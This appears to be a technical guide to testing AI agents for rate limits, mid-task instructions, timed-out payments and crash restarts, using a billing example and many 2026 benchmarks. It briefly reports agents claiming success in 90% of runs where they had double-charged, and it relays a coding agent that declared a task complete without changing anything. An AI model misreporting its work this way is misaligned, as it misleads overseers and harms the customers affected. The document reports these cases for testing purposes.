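Running one call at a time still produces an overload of 2.93 because some calls are too big for the machine on their own, so only the other half of the 5.87 is avoidable. When each call's load was hidden, GPT-5 avoided 74% of that half and GPT-4.1 avoided 43%, mainly by spacing out calls that could have run together. When the loads were shown, every model finished sooner and all but one caused less overload. DeepSeek-V4-Pro avoided nearly all of the avoidable overload.

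Within each model, getting a workflow's dependencies exactly right barely predicted whether the model would schedule the same workflow safely, with correlations between −0.05 and −0.12. This is not very surprising, because the scheduling test supplies the dependencies, so mistakes in working them out don't carry over.

The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash are hard to reconcile. In the main test, its overload rose slightly when it was given durations and processor and memory figures. In a follow-up, the same information raised the share of its schedules that stayed within capacity from 75% to 88%. Durations alone made no difference in the follow-up, so the gain came from the processor and memory figures.

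On PeakBench, a simple rule that starts calls only when they fit within the limits did as well as the best model. If the harness has the limits and each call's resource use, it can do this scheduling itself. A model in PeakBench writes its schedule once and never has to react to a refused call, so the benchmark leaves out much of what a rapid-fire task has to cover.

### Instructions that arrive mid-task

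The harness controls when the model sees a new message. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across cloud services and devices, can deliver a message by "steering" or "queueing". Steering applies an instruction to the current turn at a safe point, such as between two actions, without undoing anything. Queueing saves a request for a later turn. A steering instruction that arrives too late for the current turn doesn't move to the queue, so a test should check that the sender learns that it wasn't applied.

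For the billing agent, the right response to "leave Cedar out" depends on when the message arrives:

| Message arrives | Acceptable result |
| --- | --- |
| During Birch's charge | The agent doesn't charge Cedar and reports $200 collected |
| During Cedar's charge | The agent says that the charge had already started, and refunds it if it has permission |
| After the final email | The harness starts a new turn or tells finance that the message came too late |

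Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted six models on 165 web tasks, usually 60% of the way through. When the interruption added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 finished about 55% of the tasks and three open-weight models finished 23% to 30%. In one failed run, a user asked for travel times and then named a different starting point. The agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the map's form.

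These scores don't show how much harm the interruptions did. Every message contained information that the task required, so success rose with more interruptions (for Opus, from 5% with none to 42% with three). To measure the harm, the test would also need a run that gets the complete instructions at the start. For the billing agent, that run would begin with "collect from everyone except Cedar".

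*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of timing. An agent delegates parts of a task to other agents and receives their results either one by one while it works or all together at the end. Across 200 tasks, average success was 26.0% when results arrived one by one and 29.7% when they arrived together. All nine models did worse with one-by-one results, by 1 to 6 percentage points. If timing made no difference, all nine would do worse by chance in only about one in 500 experiments.

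Duplicate messages caused the most trouble. On a 100-point scale for handling an incoming result, agents averaged 8.6 when a message repeated something they had already dealt with. The score includes zeros for runs that ended before the message arrived, so it doesn't measure confusion alone. Still, sending "leave Cedar out" twice is easy to add to the test. Telling three of the agents to rebuild their plans after every message raised their overall scores by only about three points.

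*AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models two or three tasks at once, with delayed tool replies. The best of 19 older models, GPT-4.1, completed 67% of the individual tasks but only 38% of the full sets. Most of that gap arises because a full set counts only if every task in it succeeds. If each task independently had a 67% chance of success, a model would complete 45% of pairs and 30% of triples. Testers should run the same tasks separately before attributing failures to the overlap.

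### A recipe for a rapid-fire task

The recipe uses the payment service with the 10-token bucket.

1. **Build the limit.** The simulated service copies the real one's error messages and enforces any wait that it announces.
2. **Check it with scripts.** A script that sends 10 charges and then 2 per second must finish 40 invoices in about 15 seconds. A script that sends all 40 once and marks every invoice paid must fail.
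3. **Set the time limit.** In T seconds, the service accepts at most 10 + 2T charges. The limit should leave room for that and for the model's usual thinking time, or the test will punish agents that wait properly.
4. **Raise the load in steps.** For bursts, the agent might get 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 invoices, with 20 runs at each step. For sustained load, invoices might arrive at 1, 2, 3 and 4 per second for ten minutes.
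5. **Stop the load and keep measuring.** The run continues until the backlog is gone or the time limit expires.

| Measure | How to count it |
| --- | --- |
| Finished work | Invoices charged once and correctly marked paid within the time limit |
| Refused calls | Refusals in the service's log; a burst of 40 makes 30 unavoidable |
| Duplicates | Customers with more than one charge in the effect ledger |
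| Dropped requests | Invoices that the agent neither charged nor reported as unpaid |
| Time to recover | Time from the end of the load until new charges go through without queueing |

*PARD* (2026), a study of systems that serve AI models, raises the request rate until the amount of useful work finished on time levels off. Testers can use the same method to find the breaking point under sustained load. Here, finished work should level off at about 2 charges per second, the service's own limit. The agent or its harness breaks at the load where finished work starts to fall, or where the first duplicate or dropped request appears. Once testers know the load levels just below and above that point, a few more runs between them will narrow it down.

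Repeating the breaking step with a script in place of the model helps locate the fault. If the script requests each charge once and the harness still loses some, the harness needs repair. If all the script's charges go through, the tester should look at how the model responded to the refusals.

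## Testing writes whose outcome is unknown

Suppose the billing agent's second charge, $80 to Birch, times out. As before, the network may have lost the request, so Birch was not charged, or it may have lost only the reply, so Birch was charged. Engineers call the second case a lost acknowledgement. The request may also still be waiting somewhere, and the charge will go through later, which is called a late commit. The model reads "request timed out" in all three cases.

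The agent can look up Birch's recent charges (a read-back). If the charge went through and only the reply was lost, the charge will be listed and the agent can move on. If it isn't listed, it may have failed or may still go through, and charging again is safe only if it failed.

### Building matched cases

Many payment services accept an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller attaches to a request. The service executes only one request per key and returns the original result for any repeat. The table shows what Birch pays under four ways of handling the timeout.

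| After the timeout, the agent | Request lost | Reply lost | Charge lands 90 seconds later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charges Birch again at once | $80 | $160 | $160 |
| Gives up on Birch | $0 | $80 | $80 |
| Checks at once and charges again if it finds nothing | $80 | $80 | $160 |
| Repeats the request with its original key | $80 | $80 | $80 |

An agent that always retries would get a perfect score on a suite made only of lost requests, and one that never retries would avoid every double charge on a suite made only of lost replies. Each case therefore needs a partner that looks the same to the agent as the original case, and the agent should pass only if it handles both correctly. The late charge is the only case in the table that distinguishes an agent that checks from one that reuses a key.

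*FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) shows that a program that gambles can score well when tasks are not paired. The programs in this benchmark act for a merchant and decide whether to ship goods while a payment is pending. The 321 tasks include 45 pairs in which all the records look the same when the program decides, but the payment later settles in one case and fails in the other. A program that shipped at the first sign of payment had the second-highest accuracy over all tasks, 65.7%, because most payments settle. On the pairs, it lost more money than any other program.

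The injector described earlier can already lose a request or a reply by failing the call before or after the tool acts. To simulate a late commit, it returns a timeout, keeps the request, and forwards it 90 simulated seconds after the agent sent it, whatever the agent has done in the meantime. The run has to continue until the tool has processed every held request, or the test will miss a double charge that happens after the agent's final email.

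Everything the agent can see has to match in both cases of a pair, including how long the timeout takes. In Sharma's simulator, a settled payment sent messages to four systems and a failed payment to only one, so the two cases used different numbers of random draws and had different delays. Until Sharma fixed this and some related bugs, only one of the 45 pairs matched under all five random seeds.

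*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) presents LIMBO, a benchmark of writes whose outcome is unknown, and tests whether agents can distinguish writes that took effect from those that did not. In pairs of cases that differed only in whether the timed-out write had taken effect, the agent's first action after the timeout was the same 87% of the time. Two runs of the same case agreed 82% of the time, so the agent could not tell from the timeout whether the write had taken effect.

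### Why checking is not enough

An agent handles a task exactly once if every required side effect happens and none happens more often than required. Li proves that if requests can take effect arbitrarily late, no agent can guarantee this by checking alone.

Suppose a charge without a key times out at time 0. In one world, the charge never happens. In another, it goes through after a delay d. Read-backs lag behind by a time L, so the late charge shows up only at d + L. Li's claim is that if an agent always completes the task within time T in the world where the charge was lost, it always double-charges in the late world whenever d is greater than T + L. The proof has four steps:

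1. If the charge was lost, Birch pays only if the agent sends it again. An agent that always finishes by time T therefore sends it again by time T.
2. In the late world, the original charge doesn't show up until after T. Up to then, every query returns the same answer in both worlds.
3. The agent can act only on what it observes, so it sends the second charge in the late world too.
4. The original charge then goes through as well, and Birch pays twice.

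Step 2 requires only that d + L > T, so the result is slightly stronger than Li states. If the agent always finishes within ten minutes and the ledger runs two minutes behind, any charge that arrives more than eight minutes late causes a double payment, and a slower ledger lowers that threshold.

The proof still leaves the agent some options. If the service guarantees that every charge lands within two minutes, the agent can wait two minutes plus the ledger's lag and then check. It can also decline to finish and report the charge as uncertain. A status query that shows requests still in progress would also work, but the proof assumes there isn't one. An ordinary query isn't enough. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that a query can correctly report the current number of charges while an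 earlier request is still in flight.

Li's other proposition is that a key solves the problem if the service executes each key at most once and returns the original result for repeats. If a batch stops halfway, repeating it with the same key must resume where it stopped. The agent repeats its request with the same key until the service confirms the charge, so at least one copy takes effect. Every copy carries that key, including any still in flight, so at most one takes effect.

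This proof depends on two conditions, and a test can break either one. The original request must carry the key, because a key added on the retry can't identify a request that went out without one. The service must also still have the key stored when the last copy of the request arrives. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) notes that a draft internet standard for these keys lets each service choose how long to keep them. If the payment service keeps keys for 24 hours and a queue holds a retry for 30 hours, Birch can pay twice even though the agent did everything right.

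### The LIMBO experiments

LIMBO simulates six services: social media posts, billing, tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Its 12 task templates resemble office work. One of them, in which the agent charges two or three customers and emails finance, is nearly the same as the billing task. The injector has 12 types of fault, including redelivery, where the network delivers a request twice and the agent sees an ordinary success.

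Li ran nine models in a minimal harness and some of them also in three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI), for 25,930 runs in total. The grader used only an effect ledger and the final state of the services, with no language model as a judge. It counted a double charge even if the agent later refunded it.

The table shows how often agents duplicated the affected write. The six frontier models are GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. The two weaker models are MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini. Li left GPT-4.1 out of the averages because it completed only 87% of its runs.

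| Fault | Frontier models | Weaker models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timeout, reply lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| Server error, though the write went through | 8% | 47% |
| Timeout, write lands 90 seconds after the request | 56% | 70–71% |
| Success, but the write happened twice | 74% | 75% |

Frontier models rarely went wrong when only the reply was missing, because they nearly always checked before acting. Checking failed when the write committed late, because the check found nothing. The failure rate for late commits ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. In one run, GPT-6 Astra asked a human operator what had happened to a post and avoided a duplicate. Across the eight models, agents avoided duplicates in 99% of the 84 runs in which they never repeated the late write.

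All eight models scored 74% or 75% on redelivery. Agents had no error to react to, so these scores mostly measure how many of the benchmark's writes were unsafe to repeat and had no idempotency key.

Some agents waited before trying again, but they timed the wait from the error instead of from when the write took effect. Suppose the email to finance times out after 30 seconds, leaves the server at 90 seconds, and takes another two minutes to appear in the Sent folder. An agent that waits two minutes after the error checks the folder at 150 seconds, but the email doesn't appear until 210 seconds. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a late write produced a duplicate, nearly always on services with delayed read-backs like this one.

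Li also estimated how much of the explained variation in duplicates came from each factor. When an immediate read-back could show whether the write had happened, the model accounted for 53% and the tool contract (what the tool promises its callers, such as whether it accepts keys) for 30%. When a read-back couldn't show this, the contract accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. These shares depend on which models and contracts the study included. Among the strong models in the harness experiment, the model's share for faults that a read-back could settle fell to 39%. Li separated the two groups of faults after seeing results. In the planned analysis, which pooled them, the model accounted for only 9%.

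The harness accounted for 3% at most. Running the same models, the four harnesses had duplicate rates between 26% and 30%.

### Adding keys to every write

In LIMBO's normal setup, only charges and posts on one social platform accept a key. Li then gave four models the same tasks with a key available on every write that wasn't already safe to repeat.

| Fault | Keys on a few writes | Keys on every write |
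| --- | --- | --- |
| Timeout, reply lost | 9% | 4% |
| Server error, though the write went through | 21% | 6% |
| Timeout, half a batch done | 25% | 0% |
| Timeout, write lands late | 61% | 9% |
| Success, but the write happened twice | 74% | 7% |
| All faulted runs | 28% | 4% |

The bottom row includes faults where the write never happened, which rarely lead to duplicates. The agents attached a key in 98% of faulted runs without being told to.

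The remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted the key or changed it when they retried. Agents repeated 432 late writes with the original key, and none of these caused a duplicate. They repeated another 56 whose original request had no key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. In two other cases, an agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries caused a duplicate.

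The harness should therefore create one key for each intended action and keep it fixed. For Birch, it could use the invoice number, which stays the same even if the model phrases its next request differently. When an agent delegates work to another agent, AWS advises passing on the key or one derived from it.

Li tested a guard that attached keys automatically, checked before repeating an uncertain write, and blocked repeats that it couldn't check. With keys on every write, the guard brought exactly-once success to 99%. Without them, even a reference program that could see requests in flight reached only 87%, because no software on the agent's side can undo a double delivery that the service accepts.

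### Waiting instead

Some services will never accept keys, so Li also measured how well waiting works. The harness held back any repeat of an uncertain write for a set time plus the known read-back lag, then checked whether the write had landed. Writes landed either exactly 90 seconds after the agent sent them or after a random delay between 40 seconds and two hours.

| Method | Exactly-once success, 90-second delay | Exactly-once success, random delay | Simulated minutes per run, random delay |
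| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent decides for itself | 39% | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | – | – |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 15 minutes | – | 71% | 14.3 |
| Wait 1 hour | – | 84% | 49.9 |
| Keys on every write, with the guard | 93% | 94% | 1.5 |

When the delay was short and known, waiting worked better than idempotency keys, because it worked whether or not the original request had carried a key. With random delays, an hour's wait was long enough for only 82% of the writes. The success rates depend on the range of delays Li chose, but any fixed wait fails for writes that land after it ends.

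### Retries the model never sees

Li also tested client software with the common default of resending a request up to three times after a timeout or server error. Exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. If a reply gets lost, the software repeats the write before the model can check.

This change would look good on ordinary measures. Nearly every run still completed its task, the average number of tool calls fell from 8.7 to 6.6, and runs took 0.7 simulated minutes instead of 1.7. A team that tracked only these measures would probably keep the retries. The double charges would show up only in the effect ledger, since agents reported success in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated something.

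Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *UndoBench* with two small Llama models. When the reply to a completed write was lost, plain retries produced duplicates in 53% of trials. The team also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, counting only tasks that a model could finish when there was no fault. Plain retries recovered 21% of these tasks. Attaching a key to every write raised this to 33%, because only three of the 12 tools recognised keys. Once all 12 did, recovery reached 97%. Testers therefore have to check that the service honours the key, by sending the same request twice and counting the effects.

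### Writes that agents cannot check

Frontier models duplicated 13% of writes when they had no read-back to check whether a write had succeeded, 28% when they had an up-to-date read-back, and 31% when the read-back lagged. These figures exclude redelivery and writes that are safe to repeat. Without a read-back, the agents asked the human operator for help in 87% of runs. When they had one, they usually trusted an empty result and retried the write.

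This doesn't mean that services should remove their read-backs, because the writes without a read-back all went to a single social platform and the simulated operator always told the truth. The operator also took 15 minutes to answer, and by then a write delayed by 90 seconds had gone through. A company would need someone equally available and well informed to get the same benefit.

Telling an agent that something else will check can also do harm. In runs without keys, Li's guard told the model that it would verify before any identical retry. GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator for help in 3% of late-commit runs, down from 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The guard's check couldn't detect requests in flight any better than the model's own check could.

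A read-back also has to distinguish the write in question from similar ones. Birch may have paid another $80 last month, so a list of charges might not show whether the new charge went through. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend putting a searchable marker in the write when the service doesn't support idempotency keys. For the billing agent, this could be the invoice number in the charge's description or the email's subject line.

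### Three related studies

Three other projects studied the same problem at about the same time. *Did It Happen?* (Sun, 2026) used matched timeouts in 81 software-engineering task templates, where a write had either happened or not and the agent could not see which. According to Li, the five models Sun tested retried blindly about half the time when they had neither a status query nor a stable key. Sun left out delayed read-backs and partly completed writes. The matched cases show whether an agent acts without checking, but an agent that checks once could pass all of them.

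Gopnal Swamy's IdempotencyBench (2026) also counts effects in a hidden ledger, but its reported results come from scripted agents. Gopnal Swamy argues that exactly-once behavior depends on the system that executes the calls, not on the prompt. Li's results are consistent with this for late commits and redelivery, but the prompt matters a good deal for faults that the agent can resolve by reading back the state. Li's tasks normally end with an instruction to perform every action exactly once. When Li removed this instruction for six models, duplicates on these faults rose from 12% to 22%.

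In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) built a wrapper that checks whether a write took effect before repeating it. They ran one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, 300 times on two tasks. At the highest fault rate, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicates to 20% on both tasks, from 72% on one and 76% on the other. A separate experiment suggested that most of the benefit came from checking. Agents that checked but never retried completed about 80% of tasks, compared with 72% for the full wrapper and 58% for agents that retried without checking.

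The comparison overstates the wrapper's practical benefit, because the baseline prompt told the model to retry without checking and to leave out keys. When Li rebuilt the wrapper and compared it with agents that were free to check, the wrapper made almost no difference for frontier models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 77% with and without it, while MAI-Code-1.1-Flash improved from 59% to 62%.

The wrapper's keys can also fail because each depends partly on a block of time. A retry that falls into the next block gets a new key and may charge Birch again. Two separate $80 charges to Birch within one block would get the same key, and the service would drop the second. A test should include both cases.

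### What the suite should vary

The right response to "request timed out" depends on the tool contract, so a suite needs several contracts for the same charge.

| Payment service | Correct response to Birch's timeout |
| --- | --- |
| Accepts a key, and the original request carried one | Repeat the request with that key |
| No keys, but every charge lands within two minutes and the lookup is current | Wait until the two minutes are over, check, and charge again only if nothing shows up |
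| No keys, a current lookup, and no limit on delays | Check, and if nothing shows up, report the charge as uncertain or ask a person |
| No keys and no lookup | Report the charge as uncertain or ask a person |

In the bottom two rows, an agent can't safely collect Birch's $80 if the request was lost, unless a person intervenes, so testers should expect the completion check to fail. They also have to decide how to score agents that charge again and avoid a double charge only by luck. LIMBO's grader counts a retry as a success if the original request never ran, even when the agent had no way of knowing that.

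*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) scores the agent's decision separately from the result. It counts a retry as justified if a valid key protects it, or if the agent has proof that the original request ended without taking effect and can't take effect later. It then replays each decision in all three hidden situations. In one test, 41 of 120 replays finished the task with exactly one effect, but 11 of those came from unjustified retries that worked only because the original request had failed.

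RetryBench also shows that a label in the prompt can mislead a model. Each prompt gave the model a valid key, and some prompts added an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated the request with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. The experiment used only four small tasks with one decision each, so it doesn't measure how often a label would mislead a model in a real system.

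In LIMBO, two paraphrases of the system prompt hardly changed the results, but removing information did. Removing the statements about read-back delays from the tool descriptions raised the duplicate rate from 22% to 34%. Removing the request to act exactly once raised late-commit duplicates from 58% to 71%, but had little effect on redelivery, where the rates were 74% and 75%. Testers should therefore use the real tool descriptions along with the production prompt, and also try a version of the instructions that explicitly asks for each action to happen exactly once.

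For the billing agent, testers could combine four faults (a lost request, a lost reply, a late charge and a double delivery) with the four contracts and two versions of the instructions. That makes 32 combinations, or 640 runs if each is run 20 times. They can save 80 runs by testing double delivery with only one version of the instructions. If the service doesn't accept keys, a double delivery charges Birch twice whatever the agent does, so testers should record it as a fault in the tool and leave it out of the agent's score.

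## Designing tasks with a restart in the middle

After a timeout, the billing agent still has a record that it tried to charge Birch. If the agent's process dies, its replacement may not have that record. Restarts are routine in production because companies install new versions, machines run out of memory, and platforms move programs between machines. A restart test stops part of the system at a chosen moment, lets it come back, and checks whether every customer has paid exactly once.

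### What can restart, and what it loses

Many deployed agents run in a container, an isolated package of a program and its files that a platform such as Docker starts, stops and replaces. Restarting the process in a container clears the process's memory but keeps the container's files. Replacing the container also discards the files, except those on a volume, which is storage outside the container.

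| What restarts | What it loses | What survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool server | Requests in progress, and anything it kept only in memory, such as a list of used idempotency keys | The agent's history, and charges already made |
| The agent's process | Any history and plans that the harness hadn't saved | Files in the container, and databases |
| The agent's container | The same, plus the files inside it | Volumes and outside databases |
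| Only the conversation | Everything the model could read, apart from what the harness carries over | The process, its files and its tools |

A conversation may restart when it grows too long and the harness begins a new one from a summary. This can go wrong even if no program has crashed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) relays a practitioner's account of a coding agent that inherited a nearly finished task list from an earlier attempt that had changed nothing. The agent ticked off the remaining items and declared the task complete, also without changing anything.

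A harness survives a restart by saving checkpoints, which are records of progress that let an interrupted run continue without repeating finished work. In *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, Zhang and Liu (2026) interrupted scripted tasks at the last of eight steps. Tasks took 16 step attempts in total when they started over and nine when they resumed from a checkpoint.

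How much progress a crash loses depends on when the harness saves. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes two agent frameworks, which are libraries for building harnesses. LangGraph saves after each round of steps, and resuming from a checkpoint runs all later steps again, including their tool calls. By default, CrewAI saves when a whole task finishes. If the billing job is one task and the harness crashes just before sending the email, there is no checkpoint to resume from.

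Restoring a checkpoint also changes nothing outside the agent. Birch's $80 stays charged even if the restored history predates the charge. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that enforces exactly-once execution of tool calls, so a company can't assume that its own framework does.

### The 21 kill points

For each of the billing agent's seven calls, the process can stop before the harness sends the call, after the tool has acted but before the harness saves the result, or after the harness saves it, which makes 21 cases. Suppose the replacement process resumes at the first call with no saved result.

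| The process dies | Two reads (calls 1 and 6) | Five writes (calls 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the harness sends the call | Correct | Correct |
| After the tool acts, before the harness saves the result | Repeats a harmless read | Repeats a charge, a batch update or an email |
| After the harness saves the result | Correct | Correct |

Only the five cases in which the world has changed and the saved history doesn't show it cause trouble. The batch update is the mildest. Setting three invoices to "paid" again does no harm, but if the tool posts a payment entry each time, the ledger will show $800 collected.

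More frequent checkpoints can't remove these five cases, because the payment service and the checkpoint database are separate systems and one of them always changes first. If the harness saved "Birch charged" before sending the charge, a crash in between would leave Birch's invoice marked paid with no money collected.

The saved history is also the same whether the process died just before sending Birch's charge or just after the charge went through, so the test needs both cases as a matched pair.

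Without any checkpoints, far more cases fail. Suppose the replacement starts again from call 1:

| When the process dies | Cases | What a fresh start does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the first charge goes through | 4 | Completes the task correctly |
| After the first charge, before the batch update takes effect | 9 | Charges one, two or all three customers again |
| After the batch update, before the email goes out | 6 | Finds no unpaid invoices, so finance gets no email or one saying "$0" |
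| After the email goes out | 2 | Does nothing, or sends a second email saying "$0" |

A script that always starts from call 1 can therefore serve as a control that must fail, and Jarmak also recommends including one. If the script passes any of the nine double-charging cases, the kill missed its target, the test is hiding effects, or the test is helping the replacement.

### Running the crash check

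1. **Record a clean run.** Its effect ledger and final state are the reference.
2. **Tie the kill to an event.** For the dangerous case at call 3, the injector forwards Birch's charge, waits until the payment service has recorded it, and holds the reply. The test then kills the agent's process. A timer set to two seconds would hit whatever the process happened to be doing at that moment.
3. **Kill without warning.** The test uses SIGKILL, a signal that ends a process before it can run any more code. It then reads the exit status to confirm the kill. If the process ended in any other way, the run doesn't count.
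4. **Start a replacement the way the company's platform would.** The replacement may use whatever the real system saved, but the test must not tell it anything from the effect ledger.
5. **Compare.** When the replacement finishes or stops, the test checks every side effect and the final state against the clean run.

An injector that sees only tool calls can't detect when the harness has saved a result. To solve this, Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, wrapped the checkpoint store in code that counts completed saves and freezes the store at a chosen save. A tester can instead delay the model's reply to catch a run between calls. Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026), in *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, routed model requests through a recording proxy that could hold a request for up to 60 seconds while they killed or restarted the agent.

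Jarmak uses a finer list of five kill points. Three of them fall between sending a call and saving its result, when the process can die while the request is in transit, after the tool has acted, or after the reply has arrived. For writes, a kill during transit deserves a separate test case because the request can become a late commit, which the replacement process would miss if it looked for the write before it took effect.

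A script can stand in for the model to cover all 21 cases. Runs with the real model can concentrate on the five dangerous cases and the five in which the process dies just before sending the same write. At 20 runs each, these ten cases take 200 runs.

Two variations are worth adding. One starts the replacement with a newer version of the software, since updates are a common reason for restarts and the new code may not be able to read the old checkpoint. The other kills the replacement too, since one clean recovery doesn't guarantee a second. Jarmak cites a benchmark of data-processing systems in which the effect of a failure changed over successive failures.

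### Three acceptable endings

Jarmak accepts three outcomes when a process dies between an effect and its saved result.

- The replacement gets the original result back. For Birch, it repeats the charge with the original idempotency key. The key has to survive the crash, so the harness must save it before sending the request or be able to work it out again.
- The replacement reaches the same final state. It looks up Birch's charge, finds it, and moves on to Cedar.
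- The replacement stops and reports that it doesn't know whether Birch has paid.

The last of these fails the completion check, but it is a correct ending when the payment service offers neither keys nor a reliable lookup. In a demonstration on Jarmak's own system, a process died after sending a code host a request to merge a change. A naive version repeated the request after the restart and reported success. A guarded version sent the request only once, alerted a person and marked the run as failed.

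The guarded version saved its intention to act before acting. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) builds a similar rule into a runtime for agents, which sorts interrupted calls into three groups. If the runtime finds no saved intention, it never made the call. If it finds an intention and can establish that sending had not begun, it releases the reservation. If sending may have begun, the outcome is unknown. The runtime never automatically resends a call whose outcome is unknown, though it can look up a receipt if the service provides one. It doesn't treat a timeout or a dead process as evidence that the call failed.

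A system that stopped after every crash would be useless, so a suite should also require the agent to finish whenever the saved evidence is sufficient, as it is after a kill that follows a completed save. Guards can also block necessary work. In another of Jarmak's systems, one guard covered both a read and an irreversible write. When the read failed temporarily, the guard marked the whole unit as finished, so the write never happened. The monitor that should have detected the missing write relied on the same record and raised no alert.

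### The Resume Contract

The table of kill points assumes that a framework uses its saved results. Khan tested that assumption on framework versions current in July 2026, using six requirements called the Resume Contract.

| Requirement | In plain words | A violation in the billing task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefix continuation | A run continues from its last saved state | The run starts from an empty history although Alder's charge was saved |
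| Effect exactly-once | Crashes and resumes never repeat a side effect | Alder pays twice |
| Fork determinism | A deliberate second answer to the same question starts a new branch that follows it | Finance reruns an approval with "no", and the framework acts on the earlier "yes" |
| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to save data that breaks its declared format | It saves Birch's invoice without an amount |
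| Consume-once | One approval releases a paused run only once | A double click on "approve" charges Birch twice |
| Recovery determinism | The same saved data always leads to the same recovery decision | One recovery repeats Birch's charge, and another from identical data skips it |

A computer check of a reference design found that all six can hold together. But fork determinism conflicts with consume-once unless each message shows what the sender wants. Suppose a paused run receives "approve" twice. The second message might be an accidental duplicate, which should do nothing, or a deliberate rerun, which should charge again on a new branch. If the two messages are identical, any program must treat both cases alike and will get one wrong. Marking deliberate reruns solves the problem.

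Khan ran five frameworks with ordinary Python functions in place of a language model, so chance variation in a model's answers couldn't affect the results. A database outside the framework counted the side effects in the crash tests.

| Framework | What happened on resuming |
| --- | --- |
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | After a crash, it repeated a completed task although it had saved the result. After a planned pause, it didn't |
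| CrewAI 1.15.2 | It repeated a completed step, although the documentation for its checkpoints promises otherwise |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | One documented method repeated nothing. Another repeated the work before a pause, as its documentation warns |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | It refused to resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Restoring saved state repeated nothing, and it rejected altered state with an error |

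The LangGraph result shows that a kill after saving can be dangerous too. In a two-task run, the framework saved data five times, and Khan killed the process after each save. The fifth save completed the run, but after each of the other four, the resumed run repeated finished work. A tester who tried only the five cases in which the result is unsaved would miss this.

CrewAI's repeat was harder to see because the framework had rebuilt its state from the starting values. The step's side effect happened twice, but the internal counter showed the correct total. A billing agent relying on that state could report that it had collected $400 when Alder had paid $240. Pydantic-graph never duplicated the effect because it never continued after the restart, so it would pass every invariant but fail every completion check.

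These results apply to particular versions and don't show how often such crashes happen in production. Khan distributes a repair package for LangGraph and so has a stake in finding faults, but *ACRFence* reports that a LangGraph maintainer has confirmed the repeated execution and considers it hard to fix. Khan also tested DBOS, a database-backed engine built for resuming interrupted programs. It passed every case, including one in which the process was killed, but DBOS took roughly three to five times as long as LangGraph to act on an approval.

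### Several processes resuming one run

The same run may be resumed twice if a platform starts two replacements for it or a person clicks "approve" twice. LangGraph ignored a second request that arrived after the run had finished, but when several processes resumed the same paused run at once, each one carried out the approved action. This race is a fault in the framework, which doesn't durably mark the approval as used until the approved step has finished.

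Khan varied the number of processes from 2 to 16 and let their requests arrive up to 25 milliseconds apart. The 400 runs should have produced 400 side effects, but the framework produced 2,628. Khan ran 16 simultaneous processes ten times on each of two databases, and every run produced 16 side effects. At $80 per effect, one approval would have cost Birch $1,280.

An approved step can be repeated for as long as it is still running. When the step took two seconds, four processes all carried it out, even with their requests spread over as much as a second. A charge that waits for a slow payment service, or a step that begins with a model call, leaves plenty of time for a second click.

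Khan's first repair made each process claim the approval when it saved its answer. This failed because the framework refused the second process only after that process's effect had happened. The repair worked once each process had to make the claim in the shared database while loading the paused run, before any step began. A tester can check for duplicate charges by holding two replacement processes at a barrier, releasing them together, and counting the charges.

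### What deployed agents lose

A framework that resumes correctly helps only if the deployment keeps its checkpoints. Mastouri and colleagues examined 433 open-source agent systems built with LangGraph and shipped in containers. They used the documentation of LangGraph and the container platforms to derive 14 guarantees that a deployment has to provide, such as saved state that outlives the process.

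Of the 265 systems that need to keep state between requests, 99 (37.4%) lose it when the process restarts, and 110 (41.5%) lose it when the platform replaces the container. Of the 99, 77 include no lasting storage, and 22 include some but never save the agent's state to it. Among 56 systems that pause for a person's approval and could be judged, 23 lose the paused run in a restart.

A system that saves its state also needs a way to resume the run after a restart. Of the 61 systems that run agents in the background, where no user is waiting who might notice a failure, 54 cannot resume an interrupted run. In 28 of those 54, the state would survive a restart but go unused. With the billing agent, three customers could be charged while the ledger still lists their invoices as unpaid, and no process would ever go back to them.

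Planned shutdowns can also cut a run off partway. LangGraph's production server gives running work up to 180 seconds to finish after a stop request, but Docker kills the process after 10 seconds by default, and none of the eight deployments the researchers could judge had changed that setting. A run with a minute of work left will therefore be killed at an arbitrary point, even though LangGraph and Docker both behave as documented. To cover this case, a restart suite should send an ordinary stop request in the middle of a run and keep the production time limit.

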